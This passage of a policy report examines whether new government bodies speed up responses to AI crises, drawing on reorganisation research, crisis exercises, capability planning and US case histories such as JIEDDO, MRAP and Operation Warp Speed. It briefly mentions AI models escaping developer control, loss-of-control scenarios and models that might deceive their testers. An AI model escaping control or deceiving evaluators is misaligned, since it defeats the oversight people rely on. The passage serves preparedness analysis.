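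The finding is fragile. It is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, rather than the usual 5 per cent. A few organisations had far higher scores than the rest and could account for much of the result. The formula also gives much more weight to recent events. A major change one year before the survey scores 9, while the same change five years before it scores 0.36, so a single recent upheaval counts for more than a long series of older ones. That makes it hard to separate the effect of repeated reform from that of recent reform, although the researchers report similar results when they just counted the changes.

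The direction of cause is also uncertain. Wynen and colleagues acknowledge that governments may reorganise unimaginative agencies more often. They consider this unlikely to explain the result, because many of the reforms came from government-wide programmes and had little to do with a particular agency's performance. They also excluded the founding of new organisations, so their study is evidence about reorganising an existing AI body, not creating one. On their scale, a change of name alone, like the one the Pentagon gave CDAO in November 2026, would score a ninth as much as absorbing another organisation in the same year.

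A later study, *Are public organizations suffering from repetitive change injury?* (Wynen, Verhoest and Kleizen, 2019), used a less subjective measure, staff absence, which employers record. It followed 34 Flemish organisations from 2012 to 2016 and found that absence rose disproportionately after intense sequences of reform. Following the same organisations over time is a better design than comparing them once. But absence is only loosely related to speed. It may badly slow a small team if the only person who can run a test is away, but hardly affect a large office that can find a replacement.

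The group explains these findings by what psychologists call threat rigidity. People who feel threatened at work fall back on familiar routines, and their managers keep more decisions to themselves. An organisation can recover from one reform, but not if the next begins before it has recovered. *Repetitive reform*, a summary of the research by Wynen, Verhoest and colleagues, adds that studies with Australian and Norwegian data also linked repeated reform to less managerial support for new ideas and to "defensive silence", when staff withhold their worries to protect themselves. Such silence could delay the start of a response if a junior analyst notices something alarming in a model's test results and decides not to mention it.

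Rigidity need not slow every stage. The group cites earlier research suggesting that centralised organisations are worse at starting innovations but may be better at carrying them out. An agency with nervous managers and strict procedures might still send out a routine security patch promptly, but it would probably do worse at devising a test for an ability that no model had shown before.

Verlinden's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Does repeated change paradoxically undermine organizational adaptability?*, is more relevant to organisational latency. It drew on a Belgian government agency, the Australian Public Service and Flemish municipalities. The more changes civil servants had experienced, the less clear they were about their role, the less freedom they felt they had and the less initiative they took. Unclear roles could plausibly slow hand-offs, and Stinchcombe expected them in new organisations.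 However, Verlinden also found that chronic stress distorts people's sense of how often their workplace changes, so some of the link between reported change and poor morale could come from stressed employees noticing or remembering more change.

### Which of these results measure speed

These researchers measured things that probably affect speed, some more directly than others, but none of them timed the same task before and after a reorganisation.

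| Study | Outcome | Connection with speed |
|---|---|---|
| National Audit Office, 2010 | Gross cost of 51 reorganisations | None directly |
| Institute for Government, 2010 | Officials' memories of preparation and settling time | Measured in time, but for the organisation and not for its responses |
| Institute for Government, 2019 | Assumed loss of productivity | Convertible into days of lost work |
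| Wynen and colleagues, 2017 | Managers' ratings of innovation culture | Stands in for readiness to try something new |
| Wynen and colleagues, 2019 | Staff absence | Stands in for stress and lost working time |
| Verlinden, 2024 | Clarity of roles, freedom and initiative | Stands in for smooth hand-offs |

A direct test would measure a task that agencies do repeatedly, such as warning hospitals about a software flaw. Researchers could compare the number of days between report and warning in reorganised agencies and in similar agencies that were not reorganised, for several years before and after the change. The British government has rarely kept such records. The National Audit Office found that no department had set measures for tracking the benefits of its reorganisation, nor had a quarter of arm's-length bodies. Without those measures, it could not conclude that reorganisations were good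 value or show that they had slowed anything down.

Even with good records, comparing reorganised departments with others would be difficult because governments do not choose which agencies to reorganise at random. In their general comments, White and Dunleavy's interviewees attributed reorganisations to politics about two-thirds of the time, citing prime ministers who wanted to reward an ally or keep the Cabinet to a manageable size. If they were right, the reorganised departments were not necessarily the worst performers, which makes the comparison fairer. But when the same officials discussed particular departments, they often gave more weight to policy and the quality of services. Political reorganisations also usually coincide with new ministers and new priorities, either of which could change a department's speed regardless of its new structure.

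All of this evidence comes from reorganisations in which civil servants mostly continued work they already knew. The losses may be larger for an AI body that has to recruit people with rare skills. Civil Service World reports that the merger of Britain's foreign and development ministries cost at least £24.7 million and that turnover nearly doubled among staff at Grade 6, a senior management grade. Such losses would be harder for a testing team of thirty to manage than for a ministry with thousands of employees.

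### What a simulated crisis can show

None of the Flemish agencies in these samples had to deal with an AI model that had escaped its developer's control. Organisers of crisis exercises try to learn about such events in advance by having people act them out. In the "Day After AGI" exercises run by RAND, an American research organisation, participants play senior US officials facing a sudden AI emergency. Intelligence Rising is a longer game in which players act as governments and companies in an international race to develop advanced AI.

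Exercises like these are good at exposing confusion over authority. If two players each assume that the other will telephone the AI company, everyone in the room finds out within minutes, and no harm is done. Observers can also see which facts people ask for before they decide. If a player will not act until someone establishes who caused an attack, the exercise may reveal a source of delay that does not appear on an organisation chart.

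Simulated crises are much worse at measuring how long a response takes. Players skip the wait for contracts and clearances, and the organisers set the clock, so a round that represents a month may last an hour. Players also have no budget or career at stake, so they have little reason to defend their agency's territory. A new agency may therefore look quick in a game only because the game leaves out these sources of delay.

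An exercise could directly test the value of a new agency only if it compared governments with and without one. Organisers could give many teams the same crisis, randomly assign half of them to a government with a dedicated AI body and half to one without, and record when each team first took an action that changed something outside government. They could also add realistic waiting times for approvals and contracts. The experiment would not reproduce rivalry built up over years, but random assignment would avoid a problem in the statistical studies, which is that governments do not reorganise at random.

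### Working out what a government must be able to do

Planners can also use scenarios without any players. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) ask what abilities a government would need across many possible crises, instead of trying to predict which will happen. They point out that pandemic influenza topped Britain's register of national risks from 2008 to 2020, yet the preparations did not anticipate a disease that people without symptoms could spread. Britain's main security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, which could exclude some of the most serious AI risks.

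Their method begins with a library of scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. Each class varies along three either-or features. For cyberattacks, these are whether anyone intends the harm, whether access to the capability is concentrated or widespread, and whether the AI acts without human approval. The researchers look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations, to keep the library from reflecting the latest worry. Twelve of the 15 planning scenarios that the United States drew up in the 2000s concerned terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities officials derived from them.

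The researchers then define each capability as an action applied to a target, such as containing a model that is already in use. For every scenario, they ask whether the capability is relevant, whether the response would fail without it, how much it would help or harm, and whether a competent government could improvise it in time. The last question helps in studying delay, because a capability that nobody can improvise in time has to exist before the crisis starts.

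So far the researchers have rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and they did the rating themselves. They judged that all but one of the 13 would need advance preparation. They put the gap between what a crisis required and what a government could improvise at 62 per cent for loss of control and 36 per cent for cyberattacks, where institutions already have relevant experience. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. If these ratings are right, a new agency that speeds up one part of the response may achieve very little while another part is missing.

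The ratings also suggest that a coordinating body such as the Super Intelligence Force could help in nearly every crisis but seldom be enough to end one. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most of the rules the researchers tried for setting priorities. But when they counted only actions that would change the course of a crisis without severe side effects, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, compared with 32 per cent for containing models already in use.

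Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments name a lead institution for each class of crisis in advance and check which contacts with AI companies and allied regulators already exist. Their recommendations do not include a new agency. They argue that both steps cost relatively little and can be taken before a crisis. They cite research by the think tank Chatham House, which found that governments built their response networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and the Covid-19 pandemic, when it would have been better to have them in place beforehand.

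For the planning itself, they would use existing systems, including Britain's National Capabilities Assessment, which in 2026 examined all 23 of the country's emergency response capabilities. They found no body responsible for working out what AI crises would require across departments, and they did not propose one. The Cabinet Office, which led the assessment and might otherwise be the natural choice, is among the offices Burnham has restructured.

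A government may name a lead institution that lacks the staff, powers or equipment to lead. CISA, for example, would be an obvious candidate to lead the civilian response to an AI cyberattack in the United States, but it has lost many of its staff. Mengesha and colleagues assume a generally competent government in their ratings and leave the question of whether real agencies could do the job to a separate audit of each country's capacity.

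## Case histories of earlier security bodies

Five security bodies that the United States created between 2002 and 2020 left enough records to show where their time went. Two of them, the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, merged or coordinated older agencies after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Officials designed the other three for speed. Two dealt with roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan, and the third, Operation Warp Speed, sped up the production of Covid-19 vaccines.

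### The Department of Homeland Security

President George W. Bush proposed the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in June 2002, nine months after the September 11 attacks, and signed the law creating it that November. The department brought together 22 agencies, including the Coast Guard, the Customs Service and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which leads the national response to disasters. Most of them moved in on 1 March 2003.

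DHS's first prominent new programme, US-VISIT, began taking foreign visitors' fingerprints at airports in January 2004, 13 months after the law passed. The most urgent change to aviation security had come earlier, in November 2001, when Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) inside the existing Department of Transportation and gave it a year to put federal screeners in the country's commercial airports. The TSA met the deadline and moved to DHS a few months later. It was also a new agency, but it had a single task, a numerical target and a parent department that was already operating.

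DHS had to build a management system while already operating. In 2003 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, put the merger on its High-Risk List of federal activities especially vulnerable to waste or failure. According to HSToday, GAO narrowed the entry in 2013 to the department's management functions, and by 2021 DHS had met three of the five criteria for removal. In 2025 GAO still listed DHS's computer systems and financial management. Work to unify the 22 merged agencies' personnel systems began in 2003, according to OrangeSlices' *GAO*, and auditors were still finding gaps two decades later.

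Late purchases are more relevant than poor payroll software to how quickly a department responds to danger. GAO has found that many of DHS's major computer projects took longer than expected or fell short of their promised value. GAO's *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that some purchasing programmes lost as much as 20 per cent of their staff, and that DHS dissolved a key office overseeing its purchases in October 2025. Closing that office removes a clearance step and could speed up some projects, but the remaining staff each have more work.

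The merger also left several old disputes unresolved. In May 2003 DHS and the Justice Department had to sign an agreement giving the FBI the lead on terrorist finance, which customs investigators had been pursuing. The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that the department's leaders answered to 88 congressional committees and subcommittees.

Critics of the merger most often cite Hurricane Katrina, which struck the Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005. Before 2003 the head of FEMA reported directly to the president. Afterwards he reported to the Secretary of Homeland Security, and a new national plan gave the secretary the power to declare an "incident of national significance" and so bring the whole federal government into the response. Secretary Michael Chertoff made the declaration on the evening of 30 August. The House committee that investigated the disaster concluded that he should have made it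 two days before landfall, about three days earlier than he did. It is hard to tell how much the delay slowed help to people waiting for rescue, because President Bush had already declared an emergency in Louisiana on 27 August and some supplies were moving.

The Coast Guard, which like FEMA was part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), rescued more than 33,000 people after Hurricane Katrina. The law creating DHS had required the Coast Guard's functions and capabilities to stay intact, whereas FEMA had lost control of grants that helped states prepare for disasters. This suggests that losing functions did more damage than moving to a new department. But the two agencies also work differently, since the Coast Guard has its own helicopters and boats while FEMA relies mostly on states and contractors. FEMA had also responded badly to Hurricane Andrew in 1992, when it was independent.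 In 2006 Congress returned much of the preparedness work to FEMA and restored its head's direct access to the president.

### The Director of National Intelligence

The law that created DHS made it responsible for combining intelligence about terrorist threats to the country. In January 2003, before most of its agencies had joined the department, Bush gave much of that responsibility to a separate centre under the head of the CIA. The centre developed into the National Counterterrorism Center, which in 2005 became part of another new body, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

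The 9/11 Commission recommended a single head of intelligence in July 2004. Congress passed a law creating the Office of the Director of National Intelligence in December, and the office opened the following April, nine months after the recommendation. The date of its first useful work is harder to establish, because its counterterrorism centre was already running and its early products were mostly strategies and rules for other agencies.

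The Director of National Intelligence coordinates the intelligence agencies but commands few of them. The largest, including the National Security Agency, belong to the Pentagon and still answer to the Secretary of Defense. The director assembles the national intelligence budget, but under the law that created the post, could move only limited sums out of a department without its head's consent. The limit in any year was $150 million or 5 per cent of the department's intelligence funds, whichever was lower. The law also barred the director from overriding department heads' existing powers.

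Such limits prolonged a 2009 dispute over who would represent the Director of National Intelligence abroad. Dennis Blair, then the director, claimed the right to choose his own senior representatives, a role that CIA station chiefs had always filled. Leon Panetta, who headed the CIA, told his staff to carry on as before. The White House took about six months to settle the matter and sided with the CIA.

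The main defence of the office is that it improved information sharing. Its rules required agencies to make more of their reports visible to analysts elsewhere, and required officials who wanted senior posts to spend time working in another agency. The attempted bombing of an airliner on 25 December 2009 offers some support for this defence. The bomber's father had warned an American embassy about him in November, but he still boarded the plane. The White House's review found that analysts had been able to see the relevant reports but that nobody had put them together. Before 2001, rules and habits had often kept such reports apart. On this evidence, the office may have helped agencies notice dangers sooner without helping them act faster. Some of the improvement would probably have come anyway, since the 2001 attacks gave agencies strong reason to share more.

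The office's founding law allowed for 500 new posts, and within a few years more than 1,500 people worked there, including the staff of the centres it had absorbed. In August 2025 Director Tulsi Gabbard said the office had become bloated. She announced that she would cut its staff by more than 40 per cent and save over $700 million a year, partly by closing its centres on cyber threats and on weapons proliferation and biosecurity. Just over a year later, President Trump put the office's next director in charge of the Super Intelligence Force.

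### The Joint IED Defeat Organization

Insurgents in Iraq often buried homemade bombs, known as improvised explosive devices (IEDs), beside roads. The number of incidents rose from 22 in June 2003 to almost 300 that October, when the Army formed a small task force with $20 million, according to GAO's *Warfighter Support* (2009). The Pentagon enlarged the task force in 2004, placed it directly under the Deputy Secretary of Defense in 2005, and made it permanent in February 2006 as the Joint IED Defeat Organization (JIEDDO), with about $3.7 billion. Monthly incidents rose nearly fivefold in the 28 months between the Army task force's creation and JIEDDO's.

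Before the Pentagon created the Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization (JIEDDO) in 2006, nobody had checked systematically whether an existing body could do the work. The Pentagon already had a working group developing technology against improvised bombs, and in 2002 the Army had set up a Rapid Equipping Force to buy equipment quickly. The Marine Corps could sometimes deliver urgent items within several weeks. Most of these bodies continued after 2006, and many expanded, so JIEDDO became an additional layer.

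JIEDDO's great advantage was flexible funding. The House Armed Services Committee's *The Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization* (2008) explains that Congress let it keep each year's funds for three years and move them between research, purchasing and other accounts without the usual prior approval. Its director could approve projects of up to $25 million himself. It aimed to find and develop a countermeasure within 4 to 12 months. By late 2008 it had fielded more than 37,000 jammers, which block the radio signals that trigger bombs. Its intelligence centre was answering about 170 requests a month from units in the field, and auditors found that the units valued the help. JIEDDO said in its annual report that it delivered equipment in months, while ordinary military purchasing took years.

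The military services and other agencies also handled urgent requests outside ordinary purchasing. GAO's *Urgent Warfighter Needs* (2012) compared them with the Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization (JIEDDO), which handled the same category of request. The auditors sampled requests that the Joint Staff had approved between April 2008 and December 2010 and measured the months from approval to each later step.

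| Median months after approval | JIEDDO (11 projects) | Other sponsors (27 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| An organisation receives the task | 7 | 1 |
| Money is available | 10 | 2 |
| The first contract is signed | 12 | 5 |

These figures are the closest in any of the five cases to a direct comparison of a new body with older ones, and JIEDDO, which was built for speed, was seven months slower. GAO partly attributed this to JIEDDO often receiving problems with no obvious solution, such as detecting homemade explosives from a distance. In that instance, JIEDDO spent seven months forming a working group and proving a concept before it assigned the task. Other sponsors usually left such work to the organisation that received the task, so part of the difference is only in whether the work was done before or after the task was assigned. This does not explain the whole delay, because JIEDDO should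 then have caught up by the time of the contract, and it did not.

Harder problems could still account for the rest. The sample is small, and GAO warned against applying its results to all urgent requests. But some of the delay arose inside JIEDDO. Night-time equipment for snipers took 20 months to get funded, and an official involved mentioned both trouble getting JIEDDO's approval and the services changing their minds.

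JIEDDO was also supposed to coordinate everyone else's counter-bomb work, but it lacked the power to do so. The military developed six directed-energy systems for disabling bombs, at a cost of about $104 million, according to GAO's *Warfighter Support* (2012). The Army kept developing its own jammer after the Pentagon had put the Navy in charge of jammers. JIEDDO itself paid for about 70 overlapping tools for collecting and analysing data. It tried at least three ways of listing all the Pentagon's counter-bomb projects and abandoned each one. Erwin's *Wasteful spending in the war against roadside bombs* cites a GAO count of 1,340 separate programmes.

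Duplication wastes money, but it need not cause delay. As Landau argued, several teams can be safer than one when nobody knows which approach will work. Here, though, teams often did not know what the others were doing, so they could not learn from one another's failures. Directed-energy development had been under way since 2008, but the teams did not begin working together until September 2011, after the general commanding American forces in the region complained in writing.

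The flexible money also made JIEDDO's work hard to check. GAO's *Warfighter Support* (2010) examined 56 of its most expensive projects. JIEDDO had left 26 of them out of its own approval process, and for 22 of the other 30 it could not show that it had followed every step. Skipping steps saves time at first but can cause delays later. JIEDDO bypassed the Army's counter-bomb office when it approved a $19.1 million site for practising searches, and the Army later refused to take over the site because the Army was already pursuing something similar. After JIEDDO had paid for a vehicle jammer, at least 20 design changes were proposed, including one to stop it interfering with satellite navigation.

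It is disputed whether all this saved lives. JIEDDO's director, Lieutenant General Thomas Metz (2008), told Congress that each bomb had caused more than one casualty in June 2003, but that insurgents now needed more than nine bombs to cause one. The improvement was real, but thicker armour, better training and changes in the war could each explain part of it. *House Questions Joint IED Success Claims* (2008) reports that House investigators concluded it was "impossible to demonstrate" which of JIEDDO's projects worked. Eight years later, the Pentagon's inspector general still had too little data to judge some projects, according to Military Times' *Effectiveness of some counter-IED efforts unproved, Pentagon report finds* (2016). That year the Pentagon renamed the organisation and put it under an older agency.

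### The MRAP task force

The best-known defence against roadside bombs came from outside JIEDDO. The Mine Resistant Ambush Protected vehicle (MRAP) is a heavy armoured truck with a V-shaped hull that deflects a blast from below. In *Defense Acquisitions*, his testimony to Congress for GAO, Sullivan (2009) reports that Marine commanders asked for 1,169 such vehicles in February 2005. The Marine Corps decided that Humvees with extra armour would do, but commanders kept asking. The Corps signed the first contract in November 2006, 21 months after the request. JIEDDO, which had billions of dollars and a mandate to lead the whole effort against bombs, had existed for the last nine of those months.

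Early in 2007 the Marine Corps gave contracts to nine companies and ordered four test vehicles from each. In May, Secretary of Defense Robert Gates declared MRAP the Pentagon's most important purchase and set up a task force to speed it up. The first units were ready for operations in October, five months after the task force began. That is very quick for a military vehicle, but by Sullivan's count it was about 33 months after the request.

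Production had begun in February, before the task force was formed. Output then grew from 60 vehicles in May to nearly 1,200 in December. Gates gave the programme a priority rating that obliged suppliers to fill its orders before others. The Army waived a restriction on foreign armour steel. The Pentagon paid to expand steel and tyre production and ordered thousands of vehicles before operational testing began. The Marine Corps' existing purchasing command kept the contracts, so the task force added a layer at the top but did not need to hire its own buyers.

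Several suppliers also helped by buying steel or building factories with their own money before they had firm orders. They did not have to invent much. SLDinfo's *Is the MRAP Acquisition a Model for Acquisition, Rapid or Otherwise?* (2009) points out that South Africa had already developed the technology.

By July 2009 the companies had built 16,204 vehicles at a cost of about $22.7 billion. In interviews with officials, soldiers said they were satisfied with the vehicles overall. But Defense News' *30 Years* reports that in 2007 the Pentagon expected to miss its target of sending 3,500 vehicles to Iraq by the end of the year. The vehicles also handled badly off the road, so the military had to buy another version for Afghanistan, and mechanics had to maintain several designs.

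### Operation Warp Speed

President Trump announced Operation Warp Speed in May 2020, four months after scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus. The operation put parts of the Department of Health and Human Services and the Pentagon under one command, led by a former vaccine executive and an Army general. It had no permanent staff, and the government closed it, under another name, the following year.

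The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first vaccine on 11 December 2020, seven months after the announcement, and another a week later. Developing a vaccine normally takes about ten years or more, according to HSToday. By December, the government was spending over $10 billion on six candidates. Buying several at once protected it against the failure of any one, particularly as they used different technologies.

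Most of the time saved came from overlapping steps that companies normally take in sequence. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) reports that some trial phases overlapped with each other and with animal studies, though development otherwise followed traditional practice. Companies started large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked, because the government had agreed to pay. Agencies also made contractors put supplies for vaccines ahead of other orders, according to EPTA's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021). Citeline's *How Operation Warp Speed Helps Clear Obstacles To COVID-19 Vaccine Production* notes that military staff filled in for quality-control workers at vaccine makers.

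Existing agencies and companies had already begun the scientific work. Government scientists helped design the Moderna vaccine, and its first human trial started in March 2020, two months before Warp Speed. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech took no US government money for development, though the government ordered 100 million doses for $1.95 billion. Britain authorised their vaccine nine days before the United States did. So the first vaccine would probably have arrived at about the same time without Warp Speed, but Americans would have had fewer doses of it and fewer alternatives if it had failed.

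The sharpest dispute came in the autumn of 2020, when the White House resisted the FDA's plan to require about two months of safety data after the final dose before authorizing a COVID-19 vaccine. The FDA kept the requirement, which may have delayed authorization by several weeks but also gave doctors and patients a reason to trust the vaccine.

Operation Warp Speed made the slowest progress in the final stage, vaccinating people, where it had the least control. Its leaders had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December 2020, but fewer than 3 million had received a first dose by then, largely because state health departments and hospitals had to organise the injections with little money or notice.

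### The five side by side

Two of the five took over work already in progress, so they have no clear date for a first useful output.

| Body | What prompted it | From decision to first useful output | Layer added | How it bought things | Main disputes | What it delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Homeland Security | Attacks of September 2001 | 13 months, from law to US-VISIT | A department above 22 agencies | Ordinary rules, often late | FBI; FEMA and its new parent | Unified border and travel security; weak response to Katrina |
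| Director of National Intelligence | The same attacks and errors over Iraq's weapons | No clear date; open 4 months after the law | An office above the intelligence agencies | Mostly through those agencies | CIA; Pentagon | Better sharing, with failures to act on it |
| Joint IED Defeat Organization | Roadside bombs in Iraq | No clear date; later a median of 12 months from approved request to contract | An approval step beside existing bomb offices | Flexible money, spent through the services | Army, Navy and other services | Over 37,000 jammers; uncertain effect |
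| MRAP task force | The same bombs and 27 months of requests | 5 months | A small group above an existing buyer | Emergency money and top priority | Earlier reluctance in the Marine Corps | Over 16,000 vehicles by July 2009 |
| Operation Warp Speed | Covid-19 | 7 months | A temporary joint command | Advance orders from several suppliers | White House and FDA | Two vaccines authorised within the year |

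### What the fast bodies had

The MRAP task force and Warp Speed could pay suppliers at once. Access to money also mattered for individual offices. In GAO's sample of urgent requests, ordinary military programme offices took a median of 11 months to deliver equipment, while laboratories and engineering centres took 15.5 months. GAO attributed the difference partly to the programme offices' experience and partly to their flexible funding, since the laboratories had to wait for customers to pay them. But flexible funding is not enough by itself. JIEDDO had one of the most flexible budgets in the Pentagon and was still slower than neighbouring organisations to get money to a project.

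Backing from the top shortened arguments. Gates did in one month what field commanders had failed to do in two years. A standing arrangement can have some of the same effect. In November 2009 the Pentagon set up a group of senior officials that met every three weeks to settle problems with urgent requests. The median wait for money fell from eight months for requests approved in 2008 to one month for those approved in 2010. Officials credited the group, but the wait had already fallen to three months for requests approved in 2009, and the group did not exist for most of that year. High priority is also less effective when too many programmes have it. Sullivan made this point about MRAP, whose rating worked by pushing other orders back. A government facing several AI dangers at once could not give all of them top priority.

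Both fast bodies also had a product they could count. If MRAP production fell behind plan, everyone could see it in the monthly figures. DHS and the Director of National Intelligence had to make the country safer and make agencies cooperate, and progress on those goals could not be counted each week. Progress on airport screening could be, which may partly explain why the screening agency met its deadline.

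Suppliers to these earlier bodies wanted the work, because a vehicle or vaccine maker earns more by delivering sooner. The same would be true of some AI contracts, such as paying security firms to find software flaws. It is less true of testing a frontier model, because the developer has to supply access and the testing may delay the model's release.

The fast bodies also built on work that had already started. In GAO's sample, projects that developed new technology took a median of two months to reach a contract, while projects that bought existing products took 9.5. The reason was that all the development projects, and all those modifying an existing product, built on work already under way, compared with three of the eight that bought ready-made goods. Similarly, MRAP drew on South African designs and Warp Speed on vaccines already in trials. Both also used established purchasing offices.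 Much of their speed therefore came from older institutions, to which they added money and authority. Quite possibly, an existing agency with the same money and authority would have done as well.

### How far the comparison holds

These cases are not a fair sample. Officials study MRAP because it went well, as a U.S. House panel acknowledged in 2009 when it chose the programme as a success story to learn from. SLDinfo complained in the same year that the story was "almost at the level of legend". Crash programmes that fail tend to be forgotten. In 2004 the Department of Health and Human Services ordered 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine from VaxGen for $877.5 million. The department had the money, strong support from the president, a product it could count and an eager supplier. But VaxGen could not keep the vaccine stable, and the department cancelled the contract in December 2006.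 These advantages make speed more likely, but they do not overcome an unsolved technical problem.

The fast cases also look faster when the count starts at the decision to create a body. From that point, MRAP took five months and Warp Speed seven, compared with 33 months and about 11 from the first sign of danger. The MRAP task force could not have prevented most of the 33-month delay because it did not exist yet, but the full delay was what mattered to soldiers in Humvees.

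Congress also meant DHS and the intelligence office to last for decades and handle unspecified dangers, whereas Warp Speed needed to succeed only once. A temporary body can ignore many problems that a permanent one has to solve, such as who will maintain the equipment in ten years. JIEDDO ran into this problem when it tried to hand its projects to the military services. It proposed 22 hand-overs for the 2010 budget, but only three had a place in a service's regular budget.

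The most serious doubt for AI is whether officials can specify what success looks like. An armoured truck has to protect its crew from a blast of a given size, and engineers can test that by setting off explosives under it. The FDA announced in June 2020 that a Covid-19 vaccine should prevent disease, or make it less severe, in at least 50 per cent of people who received it. Both projects had a clear definition of success before the work began. Some AI dangers can be specified in the same way. Once someone finds a flaw in a program that hospitals use, officials can define the patch and count the hospitals that have installed it. But there is no agreed pass mark for a model that might deceive its testers, and the model that needs testing next year may behave differently.

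JIEDDO is the closest of the five to that situation, because bomb-makers responded to each countermeasure by changing the frequency or the trigger, and the jammers then had to change too. JIEDDO did best when it knew what to order, as with jammers, and took longest over vague requests such as finding explosives from a distance. It also had trouble proving even its successes. The House Armed Services Committee noted that when a jammer works, the troops driving past may never know there was a bomb.

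## Official figures on how long it takes to fund, buy, hire and approve

The Department of Defense normally starts preparing a budget more than two years before it expects to spend the money. A new American security body follows that timetable and the ordinary rules for contracts, software approval, hiring and clearances, unless someone exempts it. The best figures come from the department, because Congress orders regular audits of its purchases.

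### From request to money

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) describes the Pentagon's budget cycle. Officials agree on priorities, each service and agency draws up a five-year spending plan, and budget staff turn the plan's first year into a detailed request. The request usually goes to the White House budget office in December and to Congress in February, before the fiscal year starts on 1 October.

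If officials notice a new AI danger in January 2027, they have just missed the December deadline for the fiscal 2028 budget request. The next request goes to Congress in February 2028, and money from it would arrive in October 2028 at the earliest, 21 months after they noticed the danger. If they had noticed it a few months sooner, the money could have arrived a year earlier.

Congress often misses the October date too. It then passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that funds agencies at roughly the previous year's level. These laws normally include a "no new starts" rule, which bars agencies from spending on activities that had no funding the year before. GAO's *Defense Budget* (2026) calculates that the Pentagon spent an average of about 123 days a year under continuing resolutions between fiscal 2011 and 2025. In the example above, a stopgap of average length would delay the start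 of a new project until February 2029, which is 25 months after officials noticed the danger.

Of 74 purchasing programmes that GAO surveyed, 36 reported schedule effects from continuing resolutions (stopgap funding), such as late contracts or deliveries. The sample was not representative, and GAO warned that the data do not allow a precise measure of the harm. Spending records also suggest delays. In years when stopgap funding lasted more than three months, the Pentagon committed 18 per cent of its research and development money in the second quarter, compared with 29 per cent in other years. It then had to catch up in the summer, when contracting offices are busiest.

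The current stopgap funding law, signed in early September 2026, runs until 11 December and blocks new defence production (Smith, 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*). It also extends the government's legal authorities for sharing cybersecurity information, but only until that date. In late October, Congress still had to settle defence funding for the rest of the fiscal year (Daniels, 2026, *FY 2027 Defense Funding*).

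A new body can finish its own part of the work and still have to wait for funding, as happened with a Pentagon task force for defence against drones. In September 2026 the task force and the Army announced ten awards under a contract arrangement worth billions of dollars. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon task force, Army announce billions in counter-drone tech awards*, reports that the government had committed only $50 million, less than 1 per cent of the total, and that the rest depended on Congress. Part of that gap is normal, since the headline value of such a contract is a ceiling and the military orders against it over several years, but faster contracting could not have released the remaining money.

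An organization can avoid the wait if it already has money it is allowed to use flexibly. But Congress has to create that flexibility first, as it did for JIEDDO. Executive Order 14409 gave agencies new AI tasks without that flexibility.

### Weapons, software and prototypes

Major weapons take the longest in the official figures. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 75 of the largest programmes. The 43 that had already delivered an initial capability took an average of 132 months, or 11 years. Another 17 were expected to take 149 months. GAO puts the portfolio's overall expected time at just over 12 years, up from the previous year, and expects it to rise further because six programmes have yet to set new delivery dates.

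Few AI security bodies will buy anything like a submarine, so these figures are of little use for estimating how long it takes to license a model or rent computers. They are more relevant when the response to an AI danger depends on changing a weapon or satellite system that is already years into development.

The Pentagon has a quicker route for such equipment, the middle tier of acquisition, in which programmes are supposed to produce a working prototype or start fielding within five years. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technologies. Many of those then failed to finish within five years. The F-15EX fighter, which began with mature technology, reached full production within that time. GAO advises letting new technology mature elsewhere and using the fast route for things that already work. An AI body that buys a commercial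 model would meet that condition more easily than one that commissions a new kind of test equipment.

The Defense Department has had a separate pathway for buying software since 2020. Under the law behind it, programs are expected to show that they are useful in operations within a year of first spending money, and teams then release improvements in short cycles. In March 2025 the Secretary of Defense made this the preferred route for software in weapons, and complained that the department still bought software as if it were hardware. GAO also reports that the department still has trouble getting software to users quickly. Development of the Air Force's control system for GPS satellites began long before the pathway existed, and had taken more than 13 years and $7 billion when the service's head of purchasing recommended cancelling it in late 2025.

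For prototypes, officials can use an other transaction agreement, a type of contract exempt from most ordinary purchasing rules. Companies that have never worked for the government avoid special accounting systems and long proposals. If officials chose the company through a competition and the prototype succeeds, they can give that company the production contract without holding another competition. This removes one of the slowest steps, but it also makes the first competition worth far more than the price of the prototype contract suggests.

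GAO found that the Pentagon does not track whether these agreements result in standard production contracts (Lyskawa, 2025, *GAO Says DOD Lacks Crucial Info On Prototype Deals*), so nobody knows how often they lead to equipment in use across the department. Officials can show that they signed the agreements quickly, but not that troops received anything sooner.

### Security approval, hiring and clearance

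After a government body buys software, it still needs an authority to operate, the formal security approval to run that software on government systems. An official in each organisation judges the risk and signs the approval, so there is no single average approval time for the whole government. The delay grows when organisations repeat one another's checks. A patching tool meant for twenty agencies could need twenty approvals if none accepts another's.

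In 2024 the Pentagon issued a playbook encouraging its organisations to reuse approvals. Beck (2024), then director of the Defense Innovation Unit, takes some of the credit in *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture*, his testimony to a House subcommittee. (The cover year is an error, since the testimony describes events in early 2025.) His unit had heard the same complaint about "onerous authority to operate rules" from across the military services and took it to the department's chief information officer. The new unit helped by collecting complaints and passing them to an older office that had the power to act.

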